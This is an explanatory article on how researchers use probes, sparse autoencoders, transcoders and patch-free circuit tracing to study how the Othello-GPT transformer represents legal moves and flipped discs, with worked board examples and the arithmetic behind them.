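# Sparse autoencoder features for legal moves and flipped tiles in Othello-playing transformers

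## Legal moves, flipped discs and learned features

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, trained only on lists of Othello moves. It learns to predict which moves are legal without being shown the board or told the rules. This makes it a useful subject for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. A short program can determine whether any given square is legal and which discs the last move flipped, so researchers can check claims about the network's internal workings against the truth, whereas nobody can list all the concepts that a language model should contain.

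A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal vectors into a large number of learned "features". Several groups have trained sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and compared the features with facts such as "C5 is a legal move" or "the disc on D4 has just flipped". Whether the features match these facts depends on how one defines the concept, because of the rules of Othello.

### The rules on a small position

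Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, whose columns are lettered and whose rows are numbered from the top. The game opens with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5, and Black moves first. A move is legal if the new disc goes on an empty square and an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the mover's colour. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. All opposing discs in such lines then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move passes.

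The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* include a sample opening in which Black plays C4 and White answers C3. Suppose Black continues with D3. The middle of the board then looks like this, with White to move:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | | | | | |
| **3** | | White | Black | *legal* | |
| **4** | | Black | Black | Black | |
| **5** | | *legal* | Black | White | |
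| **6** | | | | | |

White has exactly two legal moves, C5 and E3. Two lines make C5 legal, and either would be enough. Up the column, C4 is black and C3 is white. To the right along the row, D5 is black and E5 is white. The diagonal from C5 through D4 doesn't count because it runs into the empty square E3. D2 is illegal even though three black discs lie directly below it, because the next square down, D6, is empty instead of white.

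As a logical formula, C5 is legal for White if

White can legally play C5 if the square is empty and at least one line from it contains one or more adjacent black discs followed by a white disc. For example, C4 could be black and C3 white, or D5 black and E5 white.

A move is legal if at least one line qualifies, and a line qualifies only if every square on it has the right contents. Legality is therefore an OR over lines, each of which is an AND over squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same "ORs of ANDs" form to describe individual units of the network, because it mirrors the conditions in the rules.

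If White now plays C5, the discs on C4 and D5 turn white. The disc on D4 stays black, even though it sits diagonally between white discs on C3 and E5, because a move only flips discs on lines that start from the disc just placed. D4 started white and has changed colour on every move so far, to black with C4, white with C3 and black again with D3. The move list contains only the squares played (C4, C3, D3), not these colour changes.

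(Square names do not carry over safely between studies. The researchers who introduced Othello-GPT letter the rows instead of the columns, and their four opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4.)

### How many ways a square can be legal

A *line pattern* is an AND of conditions on squares in a straight line: an empty square, then one or more of the opponent's discs, then a disc of the player to move. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) report 1,036 such patterns on the full board, with 15 to 18 for each square.

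If *m* squares lie between a given square and the edge of the board in one direction, a move on that square can flip a run of 1 to *m* − 1 opposing discs, because the run must end at one of the player's own discs. That gives *m* − 1 patterns for that direction, or none if *m* is 0 or 1. A corner of the 8×8 board has three usable directions with seven squares in each, so it has 3 × 6 = 18 patterns. All 64 squares together have 1,036. The four central squares hold discs from the start, so they can never be a next move. Removing their 19 patterns each, 76 in all, leaves 960 patterns for the 60 playable squares.

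Some researchers work with a smaller 6×6 board. Wong (2025), in *othello gpt 0*, trained a 6-million-parameter network on that version of the game, and it predicts legal moves 99.97% of the time. The same arithmetic gives these totals:

| Board | Playable squares | Line patterns, all squares | Line patterns, playable squares | Patterns for one corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 60 | 1,036 | 960 | 18 |
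| 6×6 | 32 | 360 | 316 | 12 |

On the large board, 60 squares can become legal moves, and there are 960 ways for this to happen, an average of 16 per square. On the small board, 32 squares can become legal moves, and there are 316 ways, an average of about ten per square.

Suppose we extract features from the network and find some related to the corner A1. There might be a single *compact feature* that is active whenever A1 is legal, whatever the reason. Or there might be up to 18 *configuration-specific detectors*, each active for only one arrangement of discs that makes A1 legal, such as "A1 empty, B1 theirs, C1 mine". Intermediate cases are possible, such as one feature for each of the three lines that reach the corner. Long patterns need a long run of one colour and should be rarer in play, so a learned dictionary might well lack detectors for some of them.

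Flips have the same structure with larger numbers. The disc on D4 can flip along four lines, with the newly placed disc at either end of the run. There are 81 possible pairs of a new disc and the disc that anchors the other end, excluding new discs on the central squares, and every pair makes "D4 has just flipped" true.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built the original model in *Emergent World Representations*. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and a game is a sequence of those tokens. The training set most important to later work contains 20 million synthetic games in which both sides choose among their legal moves at random. The network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases after training, compared with 93.29% before.

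Memorisation cannot account for this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that excluded one of the four opening moves, and therefore a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%.

Because the moves are random, strategy doesn't help the network predict them. The best prediction gives each of the *K* legal moves a probability of 1/*K* and every other square zero. The network therefore has to identify every legal square, including those a good player would never choose.

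Inside, the model has eight layers. At each move position it keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the *residual stream*, which starts as a representation of the move just played. Each layer then makes two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the game. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to 512 numbers. The intermediate values are called *neurons*, and each layer of this model has 2,048 of them. After the last layer, a final linear map turns the vector into a score for every possible move. Because each part only adds to the stream, the vector at any point is the sum of the earlier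 parts' contributions, which lets researchers ask what each part contributed.

A conventional Othello program replays the game move by move, updating its board each time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network cannot do this for a whole game, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers. It has to work out the colour of D4 from the moves "C4, C3, D3" some other way.

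### Mine and theirs

The standard way to test whether the network represents the board is with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's internal vector as input and predicts some fact, in this case the state of one square. A *linear* probe can only take weighted sums of the vector's 512 numbers. If it succeeds, the fact corresponds to a direction in the vector space, one of the simplest forms an internal representation can take.

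Li and colleagues used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates that never dropped below 20%. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got the error down to 1.7%, and the group concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda and colleagues then labelled the discs *mine* and *theirs* ("yours" in their paper) instead of black and white, so the labels swap with every turn. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. The network does represent the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it is. In the worked position, White is to move, so the white discs are *mine* and the black discs are *theirs*. A disc's colour depends on the combination of this label and whether the move number is odd or even, which a weighted sum cannot express if the network stores the two separately.

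This encoding also suits the task because the rule for a legal move refers only to your own pieces and the opponent's, as Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) observe in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. The line pattern "empty, theirs, …, theirs, mine" therefore works for both players, whereas the network would need two versions of every pattern if it used black and white. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) still use the same encoding in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, under the names "current", "opponent" and "empty".

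A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues therefore shifted the residual stream along the probe's directions, for instance to turn a disc from "theirs" into "mine", and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The shift reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, so the board directions do affect the choice of moves.

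### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes are limited because researchers must choose which concept to look for. A probe for "mine" can detect whether the network represents that concept, but not what else the network computes.

Looking at single neurons avoids this, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a language-model neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One hypothesis, *superposition*, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. Othello-GPT could benefit from superposition because 960 line patterns cannot all have perpendicular directions in a 512-dimensional space.

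A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo the packing without being told what the concepts are. It rewrites each activation vector *x* as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where the *d*ᵢ are directions in a learned dictionary, usually a much larger one than the vector has dimensions, *b* is a constant offset, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly direction *i* is active on this input. A *feature* is one such direction together with its activations. The activations are never negative, and for any one input most of them should be zero. In the standard version that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, describe, training minimises the sum of two terms:

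$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the original vector and the SAE's version of it, $\hat{x}$. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as features become more active. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually report sparsity as *L0*, the average number of features active at once.

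Neither term is specific to Othello, and it is not clear which kind of legality feature they should favour. In the worked position, a dictionary of compact features needs two active features to record the legal moves, one for C5 and one for E3. A dictionary of configuration-specific detectors needs four, because each square is legal along two lines. The penalty therefore seems to favour the compact features. But the detector for "C5 empty, C4 theirs, C3 mine" also carries information about three squares, so the dictionary could need fewer separate board features. Which kind is favoured could depend on the size of the dictionary and the value of λ.

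Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also describe *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. If an SAE returns ten detectors for one square, the network may therefore have ten separate mechanisms or a single mechanism that the SAE has split.

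*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes the usual goal as a one-to-one mapping between features and interpretable concepts. This goal does not help much in choosing between a feature for "C5 is legal" and one for "C5 is legal up the column, over one disc", because both concepts are interpretable.

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the network. It does not describe how a layer produced it. A *transcoder* has almost the same design and a different target: it receives the input of an MLP layer and has to reproduce that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it by minimising

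$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output and the *z*ᵢ are its feature activations. Each feature has an *encoder vector*, which determines how active it is for a given input, and a *decoder vector*, which is what it adds to the output. The transcoder is thus a wider, sparser stand-in for the layer, and its features describe steps of the layer's computation. An SAE feature that means "C5 is legal" could sit in the residual stream several layers after the network worked this out. A transcoder feature with the same meaning points to a computation in that particular layer, provided the stand-in is faithful.

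Transcoders need not be harder to interpret than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from a language model, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes ordinary per-layer transcoders from cross-layer transcoders, which take the input of one MLP layer and learn to predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream MLP layers.

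### Scoring a feature against the board

Karvonen and colleagues compare features with *board state properties*, which are yes-or-no functions of the board, such as "there is a black disc on D4". They treat each feature as a classifier that predicts yes when its activation is above some cut-off.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 positions, C5 is legal in 200. A configuration-specific detector is active in 50 positions, and C5 is legal in 48 of them.

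- *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct: 48/50 = 0.96.
- *Recall* is the share of the legal cases that it catches: 48/200 = 0.24.
- *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.38 here. It is high only if both are high.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the detector outputs only 0 (off) or 1 (on), its AUROC is about 0.62, because most comparisons are ties between two zeros.

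Now add a compact feature that is active in 210 positions, of which 190 are legal:

| Invented feature | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration-specific | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Compact | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The detector has a low F1 score even though it is almost never wrong when it fires, because it responds to something narrower than the property on the researcher's list. Several such detectors joined by an OR could catch nearly every case in which the move is legal, but a score based only on the best single feature would not show this. Karvonen and colleagues designed a measure called coverage to score the best single feature, and another called board reconstruction to score features in combination.

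Each move flips only a few discs, so a classifier that always answers "not flipped" would be right most of the time without detecting any flips. Nanda and colleagues therefore reported F1 instead of accuracy for their linear probe for flipped discs, which scored 97 out of 100 at the best layer. When they subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for a disc that had just been flipped, the network's predictions moved towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. The average number of errors, measured against that altered board, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore represents recent flips as well as the current board, and uses the flips in its predictions, although it was not trained to represent either.

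A probe finds the direction that best fits a label chosen in advance, so its success with "flipped" doesn't show how an unsupervised dictionary would divide the same information. Does the dictionary represent "this square is legal" and "this disc was just flipped" as single features, or as many detectors for particular arrangements of discs? When researchers trace how earlier features cause later ones, do the resulting circuits support Lin and colleagues' claim that the network uses many independent local rules?

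## The claim that the network uses many local rules

Lin and colleagues published their claim in July 2024 as an interim report. Earlier probing work had not explained how Othello-GPT computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. Their best guess is that it does both with "a bag of independent heuristics", meaning many rules that each involve a few particular squares and are not always right. They say they cannot rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the rules.

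An ordinary Othello program uses one routine to scan a line of discs, whatever the square or direction. If the network did something similar, a sparse dictionary might contain general features, such as "this line flips", that apply anywhere on the board. The dictionary would contain no such general features if the network instead used a bag of heuristics.

### One rule in detail

The best-documented rule involves L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1 (the eight layers are numbered 0 to 7). *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study that accompanies the report, identifies this neuron by examining the sixth move of one game. After layer 0, a linear probe gives roughly equal odds that the disc on C4 is "mine" or "theirs". After layer 1, it gives the correct answer, "theirs". L1N421 makes the largest single contribution to this change.

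Letters stand for rows in this study, so A4, B4, C4 and D4 run straight down from the top edge of the board. After a player places a disc on A4, the network takes the viewpoint of the other player, for whom the new disc and any discs it flipped are "theirs". The rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are both occupied.

This is a good guess, but it can be wrong. If the move flipped discs down the column, B4 must have flipped, and C4 either flipped too or was the disc that anchored the other end. Both are then certainly "theirs". D4 usually is as well, though not if C4 was the anchor. But A4 might have been legal because of its row or a diagonal, in which case the column did not change at all. The case study checks the rule on 50 games:

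| State of B4 and C4 after A4 is played | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | Active, and right about both |
| At least one "mine" | 7 | Active, and wrong about at least one |
| At least one empty | 6 | Silent |

In the seven games where the neuron misfires, the network reaches the right answer later, but always by layer 4. One would expect this from many fallible rules that correct one another. Lin and colleagues see the same pattern more broadly, with the probe's estimate for a square often swinging back and forth across layers 0 to 4.

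L1N421 stays inactive when B4 is empty because a second neuron, L0N377, inhibits it. L0N377 is active in exactly the five games in which A4 comes before B4 in the move list. When B4 has already appeared, three attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) send L0N377 a strong negative signal that keeps it inactive. The case study doesn't trace the equivalent check for C4. Still, the word "independent" slightly overstates how separate the rule is, since it relies on another neuron to switch it off.

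In the original example, L1N421 accounts for only about 37% of the change in the network's estimate for C4, and about 60% of its activation comes from A4 having just been played. Multiplying the two gives the case study's figure of 20–25%. Two other neurons in the same layer supply another 30% of the layer's direct contribution, and they also push the network's estimates for several squares below A4 towards "theirs". Updating one square therefore involves several overlapping detectors.

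Lin and colleagues report that the rule does not generalise when shifted across the board. If a player places a disc on the top edge of a different column, the network must update the discs below it by some other means. This is evidence against a single reusable flipping routine, at least in this neuron, but weaker evidence about the network as a whole, which could still contain a matching neuron for every other column. The board itself would also cause some irregularity. D4 is one of the four central squares, which are never empty, so the rule doesn't need to check it. The same rule in an edge column would need that third check.

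Other parts of the network are more uniform. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a companion study, finds that each playable square appears to have exactly one neuron in layer 0 that is active when a player has just placed a disc there. Attention heads then carry this information forward to later moves. One head handles the square played one move ago, and another handles the square played two moves ago. Because these heads do the same job for every square, the network does share some machinery across positions, and the case for local rules is mostly about the MLP neurons.

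### Neurons that detect legal moves

To study the second step, from board to legal moves, Lin and colleagues treated each MLP neuron as a yes-or-no classifier and compared it with the 1,036 line patterns. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons each matched a group of patterns that all make the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of all patterns. Coverage rises to 90.6% when the F1 threshold is lowered to 0.9 and neurons that relate to more than one move are included.

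To check that the network uses these pattern neurons, Lin and colleagues switched them off. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities for other squares by only 0.03%. The effect is specific but small. It may be small because many neurons support the same move, so losing one hardly matters, or because much of the computation happens elsewhere in the network.

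In layer 7, switching pattern neurons off *raised* the probability of the move by 15% on average, so these neurons evidently suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that they even out the predictions, which lowers the loss when training on random games. A feature in the last layer could therefore track legality perfectly and still lower the move's probability.

### Fitting decision trees to neurons

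Singh and colleagues automated the search for rule-like neurons in 2025. They trained decision trees on 6,000 games to predict how active a neuron would be from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions. There were 320 possible questions, five for each of the 64 squares: whether it is mine, theirs, empty or the last move, and whether its disc has just flipped.

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Rule-like neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, while layers 0 to 4 appeared to build the board in a more distributed way. The trees also outperformed two simpler methods, a sparse linear model and a classic rule learner.

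The four-question limit probably makes the layer 5 figure too low. A line pattern with a run of *k* opposing discs has *k* + 2 conditions, so four questions can fully check a run of at most two. But a tree can meet the 70% threshold and still leave up to 30% of a neuron's variance unexplained, and the other 1,135 neurons in the layer fell below that threshold.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, across whole layers at a time. The network's accuracy on legal moves stayed high. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, especially in layers 5 and 6. They left out layer 7, which simple rules do not explain well.

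Their second test addresses local rules more directly. For each playable square, they picked two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one pattern (the target) and measured the effect in positions where only the target was present and in positions where only the other pattern (the control) was present. If the neurons are specific to a line, switching them off should make the network worse at predicting that the move is legal in the target positions but not in the control positions.

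| Effect on the move's probability | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons are clearly more important for their own line, but how much more depends on the measure. The paper's abstract describes a 5- to 10-fold difference, which fits the stricter thresholds on the outer squares. The average drop in probability, however, is only about twice as large for the neurons' own line as for another. Switching off neurons for one line also does some damage to moves that are legal along another (the control column), so either the neurons or their effects overlap. The 12 squares next to the centre gave poorer results,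 which Singh and colleagues attribute to more shared behaviour there.

On the outer squares, about two thirds of target moves kept more than a tenth of their probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. Part of the shortfall may arise because their filter excludes only the control pattern. Some of these moves were presumably also legal along a third line, and so should have kept their probability.

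The local rules do not seem to be completely separate. Singh and colleagues trained a probe to read the board after layer 5, deleted the directions it used, and trained a new probe. The original scored 99.4% and the new one 33%, no better than guessing among three options. The network thus seems to keep a single linear copy of the board at that point, which all the local detectors must share.

Both groups also assume that a neuron is the right unit to study. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) reports that a theory of how neurons compute flips failed, and takes the failure as mild evidence against interpretable neuron-level rules. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) drops the assumption and fits decision trees to dictionary features.

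### Local rules need not be a poor solution

Some readers of the report took "bag of heuristics" as a criticism, meaning that the network had failed to learn the real algorithm. The writer gwern suggested in the comments that the network might be too wide and shallow to find the algorithmic core, and proposed training a "skinny" one on a smaller, more varied set of games.

Another commenter doubted that a network of this shape could do anything much more algorithmic, because eight layers are too few to update the board move by move. If the board after move 29 is complete in layer 5, the computation for move 30 can use it only from layer 6 onwards. The network must therefore work with partial information about earlier boards, for example by using rules that are probably right.

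The commenter also questioned whether general rules would save anything in computing legality, since the network has to check every square in the same pass. A general line-checking rule would need a separate copy for each place it might apply, and these copies could use as much capacity as writing out the full conditions for each square. In *All of Adam Karvonen's Comments + Replies*, Karvonen, who co-wrote the report, found it plausible that the network is already "somewhat close to optimal within the constraints of its architecture", so the group doesn't treat local rules as a sign of failure. Nobody in the exchange proved a bound.

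For legality, one can make part of the argument exact. Take C5 in the lettered-column notation of the worked position, and consider four boards on which no other line qualifies:

| C4 | C3 | D5 | E5 | Is C5 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| theirs | mine | mine | theirs | Yes, up the column |
| empty | empty | theirs | mine | Yes, along the row |
| theirs | empty | theirs | theirs | No |
| empty | mine | mine | mine | No |

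Roughly speaking, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and is active if the sum exceeds a threshold. Each of the four squares has the same pair of states across the two legal boards as across the two illegal boards. Whatever the weights, the two legal sums therefore add up to the same total as the two illegal sums, so the legal sums cannot both be above the threshold while the illegal sums are both below it. This means no single neuron that reads the linear board representation can detect "C5 is legal" in general.

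A single neuron can detect one line pattern, because that only requires an AND. The natural solution is to detect lines first and then combine them, either in a later layer or by having several neurons add to the same move's score. So one should expect this architecture to produce some detectors for particular lines, even in a network that has learned the rules perfectly.

Another comment makes "algorithm" harder to define. A parallel circuit for adding numbers also looks like many simple local operations, as does an ordinary move-checking program viewed one processor step at a time. If a short description generates all the rules, they may be an algorithm laid out in parallel. The important question is then how regular the rules are from one square to the next, and L1N421 is only one example.

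### Predictions for learned features

If the network uses many local rules, legality features should mostly be specific to one square and one direction, or to a few patterns in that direction. One feature for each playable square and usable direction would make 304, more than the 60 compact features but fewer than the 960 detectors for single line patterns. A detector for one square should also be inactive when the same arrangement of discs appears elsewhere on the board.

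Legality features should also appear in late layers. Lin and colleagues found that the network mostly computes the board state around layer 5 and the legal moves in the last two layers, though without a sharp boundary between the two stages. Features in early layers should therefore describe moves, discs and flips. Tracing a legality detector back through the network should lead to a handful of board features for the squares along its line.

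The prediction for flips is less clear. If neuron L1N421 is typical, features would combine the last move with a line of discs and update several squares at once, instead of each representing one flipped disc. But Singh and colleagues also looked for neurons that match "G2 has just flipped", and two of the four best matches push G2 towards "theirs", much as a compact flip feature would.

A compact legality feature in the late residual stream would not be evidence against the claim that the network uses many local rules. The output has one score per square, so every detector for C5 has to push in the direction that raises C5's score, and an SAE could find that shared direction regardless of how many detectors contribute to it. A large number of narrow features would not confirm the claim either, because they could come from feature splitting.

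Stronger evidence against the claim that the network uses many local rules would come from the network's computation. One example would be a transcoder feature that responds to the same disc pattern at many different squares. Another would be a compact legality feature whose causes do not separate into lines when researchers trace them. A third would be finding that switching off every detector for a line leaves a move's probability unchanged in positions where only that line makes the move legal.

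## How circuits are traced through features without patching

To learn whether a legality feature depends on the discs along a single line, researchers have to find out which earlier features made it active. They usually use *activation patching*, changing an internal value partway through a run of the network and observing the effect. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) describe a way to trace causes using only the network's weights and the activations from one ordinary run. The Fudan University group tried it on its own small Othello-GPT, which has six layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers.

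### What is wrong with patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that layer's output carries information about the landmark. They repeat this for every component of interest.

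*Ablation* is a blunter version that overwrites the activation with zero or its average. Lin and colleagues and Singh and colleagues used it to switch off neurons. For dictionary features, according to He and colleagues, the choice between zero and the average makes little difference because a sparse feature is off most of the time.

Their first objection to patching is that it can put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary play. Suppose someone deletes the feature for "the disc on D4 is theirs". The rest of the activation vector may still describe a game in which D4 holds a disc, but the disc's colour is now missing. Later layers never received such a vector in training, so their response may reveal little about how they work in real games.

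Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over for the main one. In one study, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled component looked less important than it was.

The second objection to patching is the amount of computation it takes. Measuring how *n* earlier features affect a later one takes *n* runs of the whole model, and even this small network has about 1,000 active features at each move position. The earlier features that matter then have causes of their own to trace. He et al. describe the overall computation as quadratic.

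*Direct patching*, a variant that needs less computation, removes a feature from the input of one layer and reruns only that layer. By the paper's own comparison, the new method needs about as much computation as direct patching, since the number of single-layer computations grows in proportion to *n* in both. It therefore saves computation only compared with rerunning the whole model. Its advantage over direct patching is that no layer receives an altered input. The group does not claim "overwhelming superiority" but recommends the method as an efficient alternative to ablating features.

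### Where the dictionaries go

He and colleagues train a separate dictionary on each piece of the sum that makes up the residual stream: the initial embedding of the move, the output of every attention layer and the output of every MLP layer. Leaving out constant offsets, the stream is then

$$x \approx \sum_m \sum_k f_k^m\, d_k^m$$

where *m* runs over the earlier outputs and *k* over the features in the dictionary for that output. Every term has a known origin. If a feature comes from the dictionary for layer 1's MLP, it describes something that layer 1's MLP wrote.

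A dictionary trained on the residual stream would lose this information. Suppose one SAE reads the stream before layer 3 and another reads it after. Both might contain a feature for "D4 is theirs", but in different directions, so researchers would have to match the features before they could subtract one description from the other to see what layer 3 added. A single dictionary for all depths would avoid this problem, but the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, which would affect the features.

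Bricken et al. had instead trained their dictionary on the neurons inside an MLP layer. He et al. decided against this partly because the number of parameters grows with the square of the ratio of neurons to outputs. Their model has 512 neurons and 128 outputs per MLP layer, so the dictionary would be 16 times as large as one trained on the outputs. Some of its features might also have no effect on the rest of the network, because the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 128 outputs discards many directions.

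The group's dictionaries have 1,024 features each and reconstruct the outputs almost perfectly, so the sum above leaves out very little. But the group suspects it set the sparsity penalty too low, and about 75% of the features in each dictionary were dead, meaning they almost never activated.

### Tracing through attention

An attention head determines how much the current move position should draw on each earlier one, and what to copy from there. The weights that govern the copying form the *value-output* (OV) path. If $A^h_{ij}$ is the share of head *h*'s attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, the attention layer's output at position *i* is

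$$\text{out}_i = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

The dictionary for this layer computes the activation of its feature *Y* by multiplying the output by an encoder vector $e_Y$, adding a constant, and setting the result to zero if it is negative. Apart from this last step, and once the attention shares are known, everything is linear. He and colleagues can therefore replace $x_j$ with its sum of earlier features and read off each one's share. Through head *h*, feature *k* at position *j* contributes

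$$A^h_{ij}\; f_k(x_j)\; \left(e_Y \cdot W_O^h W_V^h\, d_k\right)$$

For example, if the head's attention weight on position *j* is 0.5, feature *k* has an activation of 2 there and the bracket equals 0.8, the contribution is 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8. If *Y* totals 1.0, feature *k* accounts for most of it. The bracket contains only weights, so it is the same in every game and could be used to rank connections without recording any activations.

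One obstacle is LayerNorm, which divides the vector before each layer by its standard deviation. This rescaling is not linear because the standard deviation depends on all the features together. The group holds the standard deviation constant at its value from the recorded run. This is common practice and leaves the computed result for that run unchanged.

The remaining question about a head is why it attends to one position more than another. It computes a score for every pair of positions from its *query-key* (QK) weights, and this score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

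$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx \sum_k \sum_l f_k(x_i)\, f_l(x_j)\; d_k^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top} d_l$$

Each pair combines a feature from the current position with one from the position that the head might attend to. For instance, "Black has just moved" at one position and "White has just moved" at the other could together produce a high score. A head with many such pairs would attend to the opponent's moves, and the group reports a head that works this way. The lists of pairs can be long, since 1,000 active features at each position give a million pairs for a single score.

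A function called softmax converts all the attention scores for a position into shares that add up to 1, so each share also depends on the other scores. If earlier move A has a score of 3 and the only other move, B, has a score of 0, A gets 95% of the attention. If B also has a score of 3, A gets 50%. The decomposition of A's score is the same in both cases. He et al. acknowledge that their method explains single scores but not their relative strength.

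This gap probably matters more for heads that attend to different earlier moves depending on what happened on the board than for heads with a fixed pattern, such as those that always attend to the square played one or two moves ago.

### Tracing through an MLP

MLP layers are harder to trace through because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. The simplest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It equals $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, where the gate $\sigma(z)$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Other common functions have the same form with a smoother gate.

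He and colleagues hold the gate constant at whatever value it had in the recorded run. What remains is linear, so they can again calculate a share for each earlier feature. They call it the *Approximate Direct Contribution*:

$$\text{ADC}(k) = e_Y \cdot W_{\text{out}} \left[\left(W_{\text{in}}\, f_k\, d_k\right) \odot \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\, x\right)\right]$$

The formula, read from the inside out, starts with the input that feature *k* gives to each neuron and multiplies it by that neuron's gate (⊙ means multiplying number by number). It then passes the result through the layer's second matrix and measures how far the output points along *Y*'s encoder vector.

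The contributions of all features and constants add up to the value of *Y* before its own ReLU, apart from the dictionaries' small reconstruction errors. Each contribution only approximates a feature's influence on *Y*, because removing feature *k* would open or close some gates, which the formula does not account for.

Two tiny circuits show when this matters. The first is an AND with three inputs, each 0 or 1:

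$$\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$$

A neuron like this could detect the line pattern "C5 empty, C4 theirs, C3 mine", with one input for each condition. If all three inputs are 1, they and the constant of −2 add up to 1, so the gate is open and the output is 1. Each input gets a credit of 1, and the constant gets −2. Removing any one input would reduce the output to 0, so ablation also finds all three.

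The second circuit is an OR:

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

If both inputs are 1, the sum inside is −1, so the gate is closed and nothing passes through the neuron. The constant 1 in front therefore gets all the credit, and *a* and *b* get none. Removing either *a* or *b* alone leaves the output at 1.

| Circuit | Active inputs | Output | Credit to each active input | Credit to constants | Output after removing one active input |
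|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| OR | *a*, *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | only *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

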